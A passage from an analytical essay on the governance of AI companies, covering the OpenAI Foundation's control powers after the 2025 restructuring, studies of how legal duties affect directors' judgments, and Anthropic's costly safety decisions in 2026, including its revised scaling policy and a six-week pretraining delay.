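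The case that the directors harmed the mission is stronger than the case that they harmed investors. By the time of the trial OpenAI was worth $852 billion, so anyone who had kept their shares had done very well. Fried and Reiter allow for this by saying that the directors harmed investors "or at least endangered" them. The damage to safety is harder to measure. Campbell also described a shift from research to commercial products over her years at the company, so the safety teams might have closed even if the board had not dismissed Altman. But if the directors wanted to restore effective oversight, as their testimony suggests, they failed.

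The testimony supports the view that commercial pressure led to the reversal of Altman's dismissal, but it also shows that the board had struggled to use its complete formal control before any investor objected. The board depended on Altman for information, which it thought he was withholding, and it had not built enough support among employees to act without him.

### How two attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control

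In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit would be a large shareholder but no longer have control. Fried and Reiter link the plan partly to SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on OpenAI becoming a more conventional company without a cap on profits.

OpenAI needed the cooperation of two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. Jennings had begun a review in October 2024. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. After Jennings and Bonta intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two offices approved the revised plan that October,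 and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

The nonprofit board kept its formal power in the 2025 restructuring, largely because officials outside the company could defend it. The employees who defeated the board in 2023 could threaten to leave OpenAI, but that threat gave them no leverage over an attorney general. Anthropic's trust has no equivalent protector because the company's founders never put the business inside a charity.

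Schizer testified that the charity had given up a lot of value to other stakeholders in 2025, as it had when Microsoft invested in 2023, without properly assessing what it received in return. One of OpenAI's lawyers replied that the charity's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer said it could have had more. Jennings had hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the transaction, so Delaware did not rely only on OpenAI's own valuation.

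### The Foundation's powers

The detailed terms appear in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also allows it to remove them. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up the Class N shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated public benefit, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, issue other shares with voting rights in director elections.

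Other stockholders also have a limited power to remove directors. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. At the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share has one vote, a removal would need about 49.3% of all shares, which the employees and other investors could not reach without Microsoft. The Foundation could then choose the replacements, so the investors would gain little.

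The Foundation's most direct power over models belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can order safety measures or stop a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. California also required OpenAI to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can act on a particular model much more directly than Anthropic's trustees, who would have to work through the directors they elect.

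Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, cannot sit on the for-profit company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. He would still not learn about anything management withheld from the board. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that management had kept important facts from them, and management had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT.

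California also secured some continuing oversight. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction in its own rights. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require notice, not to judge whether a new model is safe.

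### Considering only the mission

The attorneys general also required an unusual rule in the company's charter. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, not investors' profits. On all other questions, they have the usual balancing duty of PBC directors.

The PBC statute requires directors to balance interests, so the charter states that the board has already considered the appropriate balance and that, for safety and security, the result is to consider the mission alone. California's memorandum relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter change how a board manages the company. Directors are not liable for following this mission-only rule, so a stockholder who lost billions because of a delay would have difficulty suing them.

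The invented example of a three-month testing delay shows what the rule changes.

| Effect of the delay | Balancing duty | Mission-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders lose $2.6 billion | Directors must weigh it | Directors must ignore it |
| Outsiders avoid $4 billion of expected harm | Directors must weigh it | Directors must consider it |
| Users wait three months for a useful model | Directors must weigh it | Directors can count it as a loss to humanity |
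| The company has less money for later research | Directors may weigh it | Open to argument |

If waiting would cost users $2 billion in lost benefits, humanity would still gain $2 billion overall from the delay, so directors who considered only the mission ought to delay. Directors who balanced all the interests, giving each dollar equal weight, would subtract the stockholders' $2.6 billion and find a net loss of $0.6 billion, so they could reasonably release the model. If waiting would cost users $5 billion, even the mission-only directors might conclude that an immediate release was better for humanity. The rule removes investors' profits from the decision, but it doesn't always favour caution.

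The last row of the table shows the most likely way around the rule. A director who believes that humanity will benefit if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals could treat lost sales as a setback to the mission. Weiss reads the mission as including the building of advanced AI by OpenAI itself, which would make this argument legitimate. Hedley reads it as making the technology safe and beneficial whoever builds it, so the director would first have to show why OpenAI's success was good for everyone else. Campbell took a position close to Hedley's at the trial, saying that OpenAI needed huge amounts of computing power for its products but not necessarily for its mission.

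The attorneys general define the safety and security issues covered by the rule to include everything the committee does in its official role, so the committee can bring a question under the rule by taking it up. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had criticised OpenAI's earlier plans, called the rule a critical foundation for the nonprofit's control. Fried and Reiter expect safety issues to arise in many AI projects, so directors might often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit.

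But the directors of 2023 already had that freedom, since they had no legal duty to investors, and they still gave in. The mission-only rule may help a director who privately wants to delay but worries about a lawsuit. It can't stop researchers from leaving or a supplier from withholding computing power.

### The word "safely"

Critics noticed that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Gioino dates the change to the restructuring, but the timing is unclear because OpenAI has described its mission differently in different documents.

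In 2015 OpenAI promised to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Fried and Reiter report that after 2019 the mission was to build artificial general intelligence that is "safe" and benefits all of humanity. But in its November 2023 statement, the board described the mission as ensuring that the technology benefits all humanity, without mentioning safety. California's memorandum later provided that the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation would stay the same after the restructuring.

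The company's new charter defines its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, including by doing or funding AI research. The next sentence lists safe development among the things the company "may" support. Since the mission-only rule relies on the charter's definition of the mission, a lawyer could argue that safe development is now optional.

Fried told Gioino that he doesn't think the missing word matters much, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and the Foundation keeps its veto. He seems right about most decisions, since a technology that causes a disaster hardly benefits everyone. The word could matter in a closer case, such as the one where users would lose $5 billion by waiting. Under a mission to build AI that is "safe" and beneficial, a director could say that a 5% chance of a $100 billion disaster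 fails the first requirement, however useful the model is. Under the newer wording, the director has to compare the danger with the benefits. The committee could still stop the release, but it would be applying the same definition.

### The same people on both boards

The Foundation chooses the company's directors, and at first it chose almost entirely from its own board. Every one of its eight directors except Kolter also joined the company's board. They were therefore overseeing themselves, and a Foundation director who thought the company was being reckless would often have to criticise a decision they had helped make.

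The overlap should make directors less dependent on a chief executive's summary, because those who sit on the company's board hear about its plans earlier and can question its managers directly. But they also spend much of their time on sales, funding and competitors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, as saying that such directors would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

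To address this, California requires annual training for anyone who serves on both boards, to make clear that their duties are to the mission rather than to private interests. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It might help directors who misunderstand their duties, but it would do less for those who understand them and have still come to think like managers.

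The attorneys general also required some separation between the two boards by October 2026. Delaware asked for at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who would not serve on the company's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, to its board. Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment appears to meet Delaware's requirement. California's memorandum calls for one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano would not count.

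His appointment gives the board the kind of technical knowledge that critics say Anthropic's trustees lack. It also slightly weakens the claim, reported by Gioino, that Altman selected the current board himself. Fried and Reiter list D'Angelo among the Foundation's directors, and he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, which also slightly weakens the claim. Still, most of the other directors joined after Altman's return, and Fried and Reiter presume that OpenAI chose them partly because it expected them to behave differently from their predecessors.

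### From written powers to practice

When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The 2023 dismissal was at least one attempt to do so. His point is stronger if it means that the nonprofit has never succeeded against serious opposition.

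The committee's power to stop a release would be the most direct test. Stokel-Walker writes that under OpenAI's safety framework, a group of staff assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release. If the committee disagrees, it may have to overrule Altman. That would be a smaller decision than the old board's attempt to remove him, and probably an easier one to defend to employees. It would also leave Altman in place, and his removal was the main reason staff threatened to leave in 2023.

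Outsiders may struggle to learn how the committee uses this power. The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but California's memorandum does not require it to disclose when the committee has delayed a model or asked for changes. Aprill also told Stokel-Walker that companies have to publish so little that it is hard to know how well they are governed.

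A prospectus could provide some of the missing detail, such as the terms of the contract that gives the committee its approval right. OpenAI filed a draft confidentially in June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Altman said in September that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). As of 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026) and had not yet published a prospectus.

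The structure could change before then. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if investors' dislike of the structure made a listing difficult. California's agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI would again need an attorney general to agree.

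## Evidence on whether legal duties change directors' judgments

Under OpenAI's charter, directors must ignore investors' profits when they decide safety questions. The attorneys general who required this rule presumably expected it to change some decisions. Studies of directors at ordinary companies give some idea of whether it will, although most of these studies predate the AI companies.

Suppose a PBC's board votes to accept the three-month testing delay, while an ordinary corporation's board facing the same choice votes to release the model. The law may explain the difference, if lawyers correctly told the ordinary board that it could not spend stockholders' money on outsiders. The ordinary board may instead have thought it had less freedom than a court would give it. Or the PBC may simply have directors who would have waited under any charter. Founders or legislators can rewrite directors'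 duties if the law is the cause, and lawyers can explain those duties if directors have misunderstood them, but neither will help much if the choice depends mainly on who the directors are.

### Directors who voted as partners

Rose (2007), in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, tested the effect of legal duty in an experiment with 34 serving directors of Fortune 200 companies, whom he recruited at a national training seminar. They had sat on an average of six boards, and 94% were men. He randomly assigned half of them to vote as directors of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange and the other half to vote as partners in a private partnership. Both groups faced the same choices.

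One choice concerned some of the last old-growth forest in Oregon. A change in federal rules had briefly made it legal to cut the trees, and selling the timber would raise earnings in both the short and long run. The other concerned a factory that released two toxins. The government was about to limit Toxin A but not Toxin B, which university scientists had found just as dangerous to human health. Reducing Toxin B would lower earnings every year for the foreseeable future. In both cases the company's advisers had already accounted for good and bad publicity, so participants could not easily argue that the responsible choice would pay for itself.

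| Answer | Voting as directors (17) | Voting as partners (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Would preserve the forest | 1 (6%) | 7 (41%) |
| Would reduce Toxin B | 2 (12%) | 14 (82%) |
| Thinks most peers would preserve the forest | 0 (0%) | 6 (35%) |
| Thinks most peers would reduce Toxin B | 1 (6%) | 8 (47%) |

The threat to human health doubled the number of partners who gave up profit, but it made almost no difference to the directors. Some partners may have wanted to look good, since fourteen said they would reduce Toxin B but only eight thought most other partners would. Psychologists ask about other people to get around this, because respondents often reveal their own views in the answer. The gap between directors and partners is still wide when they are asked about others.

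Rose reports that if the roles made no difference, chance would produce gaps as large as those in the first two rows less than once in a thousand experiments. That is right for the toxin, but for the forest the published counts give a probability of about one in twenty-five by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The forest result is therefore much weaker evidence.

Rose then interviewed the participants individually. All of them had recognised the ethical problem. Most of the directors found it upsetting, but nearly all cited their legal responsibility to shareholders to explain their votes. "I cannot violate my responsibility to owners because I have personal feelings," one said. The partners did not give legal liability as a reason. Rose concluded that more ethics training would do little for directors who think the law requires them to put shareholders first.

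The directors took a stricter view of the law than a court would. The business judgment rule would very probably have protected a board that reduced Toxin B and recorded a reason connected with the company's interests. One director, a lawyer, also told Rose that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules had made it more important to show that every decision served shareholders. Those rules dealt mainly with honest accounts and independent boards. They didn't create a duty to maximise profit, but this director seems to have felt such a duty more strongly because of them.

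Rose's experiment changed whose money was at stake as well as the legal duty, since partners were giving up their own money and directors were giving up other people's. Someone might think it wrong to be generous with another person's savings even if no law forbade it. Rose answers that participants' views on corporate responsibility were related to their votes only when they voted as partners, which suggests that legal duty made directors set those views aside. But the same pattern would appear if people felt freer to follow their own ethics with their own money. Asking everyone to vote as a director and varying only the company's charter would have been a cleaner test.

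In both the toxin case and the decision about an AI model, the law does not forbid the harm, the harm falls on outsiders, and preventing it costs shareholders money. A PBC charter removes the reason Rose's directors gave for their votes. If that was their real reason, PBC directors should be more willing to delay a dangerous model. But Rose's directors had clear evidence that the toxin was dangerous, while an AI board may have only a disputed estimate of the danger, and changing its legal duties won't settle that dispute.

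Rose's experiment is also relevant to Fried and Reiter's fear that guardians with no money at stake will spend investors' money too freely. The participants were far more careful with shareholders' money than with their own. However, they had made their careers in companies run for shareholders, and most had no special responsibility for anyone else.

The one exception was also the only participant who protected the public in both cases when voting as a director. He served on two real boards as a Social Responsibility Officer, which required him to tell the other directors how their decisions would affect society and the environment. He believed this position gave him extra legal protection if he failed to maximise shareholder value, but he still defended his votes by arguing that the advisers' estimates were probably wrong and left out the long-term costs of harming people. One person's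 votes are weak evidence, and he may have taken the job because he already cared about the public. But a company that wanted more votes like his could create the position without a change in the law.

### Swedish directors whom employees appoint

Sweden provides better evidence on appointments, because unions there choose some of the directors. Employees can appoint two directors at a company with more than 25 workers and three at one with more than 1,000, but never a majority. These directors owe the same legal duties as the other directors, and a Swedish company's purpose is to make profits for shareholders unless its articles provide otherwise. If legal duties determined how directors judge a conflict, employee-appointed directors should judge it the same way as the others.

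For *Shareholders and Stakeholders*, Adams, Licht and Sagiv (2011) sent a questionnaire to the directors and chief executives of all 288 companies publicly traded in Sweden. They received answers from 502 directors, including 127 employee representatives, and from 126 chief executives and their deputies. More than a third of the directors replied, an unusually high response rate for people in such positions.

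The questionnaire described conflicts from real lawsuits without naming the companies. In one, the board of a British newspaper company that was closing down in the early 1960s wanted to pay employees more than the law required. In another, the board of the Chicago Cubs baseball club gave up income by refusing to install floodlights because it thought night games might harm the neighbourhood. Participants rated, on a six-point scale, how strongly they agreed with the choice favouring shareholders and with the choice favouring the other group. The researchers combined most of the ratings into a score for "shareholderism", a general tendency to side with shareholders.

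The researchers also measured ten personal values with a standard questionnaire. Directors sided more with shareholders if they cared a lot about power, achievement and independence, and less if they cared about the welfare of all people and nature. These four values accounted for 21% of the variation in shareholderism scores. When the researchers added whether a director represented employees, the figure rose to 37%.

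Regular directors and employee representatives differed most in the newspaper case. On average, regular directors rated the pro-shareholder choice above 5, while employee representatives rated it about 2.6 and strongly preferred paying the workers. When shareholders' interests conflicted with those of customers or the local community, both groups favoured shareholders, but the representatives did so by a smaller margin.

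Directors with identical legal duties therefore made very different judgments, and the side they took was closely related to who appointed them. Adams and colleagues can't fully explain why. The gap remained after they allowed for age, gender, personal values and whether the director owned shares. Unions may choose people who already distrust shareholders, the representatives may change their views once they join the board, or they may want to please the people who can replace them.

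Regular directors also favoured shareholders in the baseball case, although the American court had let the club's board protect the neighbourhood. Scandinavian law professors told the researchers that Swedish courts would probably decide the cases the same way. These directors apparently had more legal freedom to help outsiders than they wanted to use, so a charter that gave them even more might not have changed their votes.

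Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation change who appoints directors, so the Swedish results are more relevant to them than most research on legal duties. The results give some support to the designers' assumption that directors pay attention to whoever chooses them. But the Swedish representatives sided most firmly with workers, and they were workers themselves. The public is a much more remote group, and Anthropic's trustees have chosen directors mostly from business and government. The Swedish representatives also never hold a majority, so they can oppose the other directors without facing the consequences of getting their way. The trust's four directors could stop a release, and they would have to consider how that might affect the company.

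Participants also chose between two statements of corporate philosophy for a company's website, one about shareholder value and the other about balancing the interests of several groups. All three groups of participants preferred the balancing statement on average, including the regular directors and chief executives who sided with shareholders in the individual cases. A board's enthusiasm for a public-spirited mission statement is therefore poor evidence of how it will vote when the mission costs money.

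### Laws and values in 23 countries

Every director in the Swedish study worked under the same company law, so the study could not test the effect of different laws. Adams and Licht (2025), in *Shareholderism around the World*, tried to test this with a revised questionnaire. They launched it in 2011, two years before Delaware allowed PBCs, and emailed it to 80,800 directors in 23 countries. They received 1,109 responses, a rate of about 1.4%.

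The researchers compared common-law countries, whose law lawyers often consider friendlier to shareholders, with civil-law countries, whose law has a reputation for protecting other groups. They also asked corporate law professors whether the law in their own country favoured shareholders. Neither measure was clearly related to directors' answers. Directors' personal values again were, and accounted for more than half of the variation that the full model explained. Directors from cultures that stress equality, or harmony with society and nature, also sided less with shareholders. In *Shareholderism Around the World* (2025), a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Adams and Licht suggest that rewriting directors' duties may have limited effect.

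That warning is reasonable, but the survey gives it only modest support. About 90% of the responses came from directors of companies in common-law countries, leaving few civil-law directors for comparison. The professors' ratings came from 57 people, at most five per country. Some laws did seem to matter. For example, directors in countries with stronger creditor protection sided less with shareholders, although this could reflect other differences between those countries. Before the researchers added directors' personal characteristics to the model, law explained about as much of the variation as culture did.

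The survey also can't show what would happen if a company changed its directors' duties. Anthropic and OpenAI both operate under Delaware law, so the difference between common and civil law is irrelevant to them. Their charters give specific instructions about each company's mission, and a director is much more likely to know those instructions than the general character of a country's legal system. Adams and Licht acknowledge that it requires "a leap of faith" to assume that directors know all the relevant legal doctrines.

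Directors' beliefs about their duties may vary more than the duties do. Adams and Licht cite a 2007 survey in which most Australian directors thought the law was broad enough to let them consider groups other than shareholders, even though Australian law strongly favours shareholders. Adams, Licht and Sagiv discuss a 1989 study of large American companies in which most directors considered themselves more accountable to other groups than to shareholders. Less than twenty years later, the directors in Rose's study held a much narrower view of their duties. The studies used different questions, so they don't prove that American directors changed their minds. But they suggest that good legal advice could change some decisions even if the law stayed the same.

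The research also suggests that public-spirited directors are hard to identify by their credentials. Adams and Licht found that gender mattered less than many people assume, while directors who grew up outside the company's home country sided less with shareholders than local directors did. Rose describes earlier studies that found no difference between inside and outside directors in their concern for law and ethics, and more advanced moral reasoning among business directors than among nonprofit directors. A trust that wants directors who will delay a dangerous model would probably learn more by asking candidates how they would decide particular cases than by checking whether they are independent or have worked for a charity.

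### Company sales under laws that allow concern for others

People may answer a questionnaire more generously than they would vote in a boardroom. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021) studied what directors did under constituency statutes, which allow but do not require boards to protect the interests of employees, customers, communities and others when they sell a company. More than thirty American states adopted such laws, mostly in the 1980s and early 1990s. Labour unions supported them because they feared that takeovers would lead to layoffs.

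Bebchuk and colleagues examined 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. Each company was worth at least $50 million and was incorporated in one of 17 states with a constituency statute. Private equity firms usually borrow heavily to buy companies and have strong reasons to cut costs. An earlier study that the researchers cite found that employment fell by 13% in the two years after such buyouts of public companies. Directors who cared about workers therefore had good reason to ask for protections for them, and they had time to do so, since negotiations lasted more than six months on average.

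The researchers read the merger agreements and the documents sent to shareholders to see what each group received. Shareholders got substantial premiums over the earlier share price. Executives often got extra payments or promises of continued employment. But the great majority of agreements put no limits on layoffs, and the few that did gave employees no power to enforce them. A small number of buyers promised to keep a headquarters in place or to continue local giving, but these promises were vague, and the intended beneficiaries could not enforce them either.

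The study has no comparison group of sales in states without these laws. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because if the laws had led directors to win protections for workers in these sales, the agreements would contain them, and they almost never do. That reasoning is sound for the terms of the sales, but it does not show whether the laws affected boards in other ways. Some directors might have refused to sell because they feared what a buyer would do. The researchers think this is unlikely, because such directors could usually have accepted the offer and negotiated protections. But a promise about layoffs is hard to write and enforce, so a director who distrusted the buyer might reasonably prefer to keep the company independent.

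Some evidence also suggests that American constituency statutes changed what companies did before any sale. Adams and Licht cite a 2016 study by Flammer and Kacperczyk, who used the adoption of these statutes as a natural experiment and found effects on innovation. This is evidence against the view that permission never matters. But it doesn't show that directors became more concerned about outsiders, because the statutes also helped boards resist takeovers, and managers who worry less about takeovers may invest more in research for that reason alone.

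Bebchuk and colleagues attributed their results to directors' incentives. Directors and executives gain when shareholders do, while protections for workers make a company less valuable to the buyer and may reduce what everyone on the selling side receives. The researchers considered and rejected four other explanations: unclear laws, the need for shareholders' approval, the influence of the Revlon case and a professional culture centred on shareholders.

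Directors have especially little reason for this kind of generosity during a sale, because many are about to leave and will have little further contact with the workers. Directors of an AI company who approve a dangerous release will normally still be in charge if it goes wrong, and they may care about their reputations or fear new regulation. Evidence from sales therefore probably understates how much attention an AI board would pay to outsiders, but it is still a serious warning about relying on permission alone.

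### Testing a duty to balance

The PBC statute goes further than a constituency statute because it requires directors to consider outsiders. But under a balancing duty, the directors in the private equity study would have had to discuss layoffs and could still have signed the same agreements. OpenAI's mission-only rule is stricter than either kind of law, so constituency statutes are a poor guide to how directors will behave under it. Bebchuk and colleagues' explanation could still apply if directors' incentives remain the same.

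The reports that PBCs must give their stockholders are limited evidence of a balancing duty's effects, because a company could meet all its goals if its board had set easy ones. If an AI company reported that it had completed every safety test it had planned, its stockholders would learn very little about the duty's effects unless they also knew whether the board had rejected a longer programme of tests and what that programme would have cost.

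Selection makes these reports even harder to interpret, because founders who choose the PBC form probably care more about the public than other founders do, and their companies might behave better under any charter. A researcher could compare a company before and after it became a PBC, but companies often change other things at the same time. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits, added the mission-only rule and created new powers for the attorneys general, so nobody could attribute a later safety decision to the company's new legal form alone.

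An experiment could separate these effects by giving experienced directors the invented example and randomly varying only the company's charter. Suppose that 12% of directors at an ordinary corporation would choose the delay, the same share as in Rose's toxin case, and that a PBC charter would raise this to 30%. Researchers would need about 80 directors in each group, compared with his 17, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

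Another group could vote as directors of an ordinary corporation after reading a lawyer's memo on the business judgment rule. If they chose the delay as often as the PBC directors, mistaken beliefs about the law would explain most of the charter's effect, and a company could get much the same result with better legal advice. If only the PBC directors chose it more often, the duty itself would seem to matter. The researchers could also tell some participants that investors would decide whether to re-elect them, and others that a trust would. That would show whether changing who can replace directors affects their votes when the directors and their legal duties are the same.

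## Whether costly safety decisions follow from legal structure

Until somebody runs that experiment, the closest substitute is to look at what AI companies have done when a safety commitment became expensive. In 2026, Anthropic loosened one such commitment and kept others at some cost. If its legal structure explains these choices, the trust, the directors the trust elected or the directors' balancing duty should have played some part in them.

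### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, in 2023, tied safety tests to what a model could do, and two rivals adopted similar frameworks within months, according to Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026). Under the policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless the company could be certain that it would be safe.

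Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic (2026) said the revision was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

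Anthropic has replaced the automatic trigger with Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and give its reasons for going ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that these reports cover both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic adds to that from other developers' models. Suppose rivals' models already create a 4% chance of a disaster and a new Claude model would raise it to 4.5%. Anthropic could say publicly that an overall risk of 4.5% is far too high and still release the model, because its own contribution is only half a percentage point.

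According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal argument, the board and the trust must both approve the report. GovAI describes this condition more broadly, as a decision "partly based" on marginal risk. Under either description, someone, probably a manager, has to judge whether a report meets the condition.

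This rule gives the trustees a direct vote on some models, which their power to elect directors does not. But it is part of a company policy, which Anthropic can change much more easily than its charter. By 26 May, Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy.

The board probably approved dropping the pledge, because the 2025 version of the policy required the directors to approve any changes after consulting the trust. Semafor also quotes someone it describes only as a board member, who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". None of this shows how the trust's directors voted or what the trustees advised. However, the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in the same month as the revision, so the trustees' influence was growing when the company dropped the pledge.

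People who expect commercial pressure to defeat mission guardians can cite this change as the best evidence in Anthropic's record. The company had guardians, but it always had a rival close behind, and it replaced its promise to stop with a promise to explain itself. But a director who cared only about the public could also have voted for the change, reasoning that a pause by one company alone would protect hardly anyone.

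In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included the revision in a list of Anthropic's failings. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### A model held back and a customer refused

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. One concerned Mythos, a class of models unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic first had these models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Before June, Anthropic gave access only to a few partners in cyber defence.

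Amodei estimated that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. The founders' letter in the S-1, as quoted by Gadinis, similarly describes "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Both statements come from the company's own leaders, and neither includes a figure.

Anthropic was therefore holding back its most capable model in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. Management evidently did not need a binding promise to accept a long delay. Nor was a majority for the trust's directors essential, since they lacked one when Anthropic released Mythos in June because one of their seats was empty.

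The dispute with the Pentagon was more public. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the government refused any restrictions. Amodei announced in February 2026 that the company would not drop its demands. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

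Anthropic sued, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

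Amodei's list presents the refusal as something "Anthropic has done", without crediting the board or the trust. A PBC's directors could support it, since the law lets them weigh the interests of people under surveillance against the revenue. An ordinary board could have supported it too. Gadinis points out that Anthropic sells trust and predictability to banks, insurers and drugmakers, so a board could record that giving in would damage the brand. It would also have had to consider its staff, some of whom had joined because of policies like this one.

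OpenAI, whose mission guardians have at least as much formal power as Anthropic's, reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's talks failed. Altman said the agreement contained similar limits. The guardians alone therefore cannot explain why the two companies responded differently to the same customer.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data.

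*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and better security for the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to steal to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. The passage begins "We recently decided", but Amodei does not say in it who "we" are, and he mentions neither the board nor the trust. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he added that Anthropic would postpone the work further if necessary.

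Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than a hundred technical employees from work on new capabilities to projects that included alignment. According to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the same time.

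The financial cost is harder to estimate because Anthropic can keep selling its existing models. Mowshowitz reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised sales by a tenth, delaying it by six weeks would cost a little under $0.8 billion in revenue. The cost will be lower if the company can make up some of the lost time later in development.

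The delay seems to do much less to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026) presents this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and says that the true figure is probably slightly higher. The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. When pretraining begins in January, the researchers will have better methods than they would have had in November, which will make up for much of the delay.

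A less dramatic commitment in the same essay may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic keeps to this as AI takes over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

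These estimates measure only the timing of new capabilities. The six weeks could still protect the public if Anthropic uses them to prevent a theft of the model or to correct a dangerous tendency in it. In the invented example of the three-month testing delay, all of the benefit came from making one model safer rather than from slowing the industry. But to claim credit for the delay, a board would have to show that the extra security and alignment work had achieved something, and so far the company has only stated its intention.

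### The delay and the S-1

Anthropic had given investors little reason to expect a unilateral slowdown. Mowshowitz read the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He also thought Anthropic played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In the filing, Anthropic describes a business plan built around using AI to improve AI, and says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

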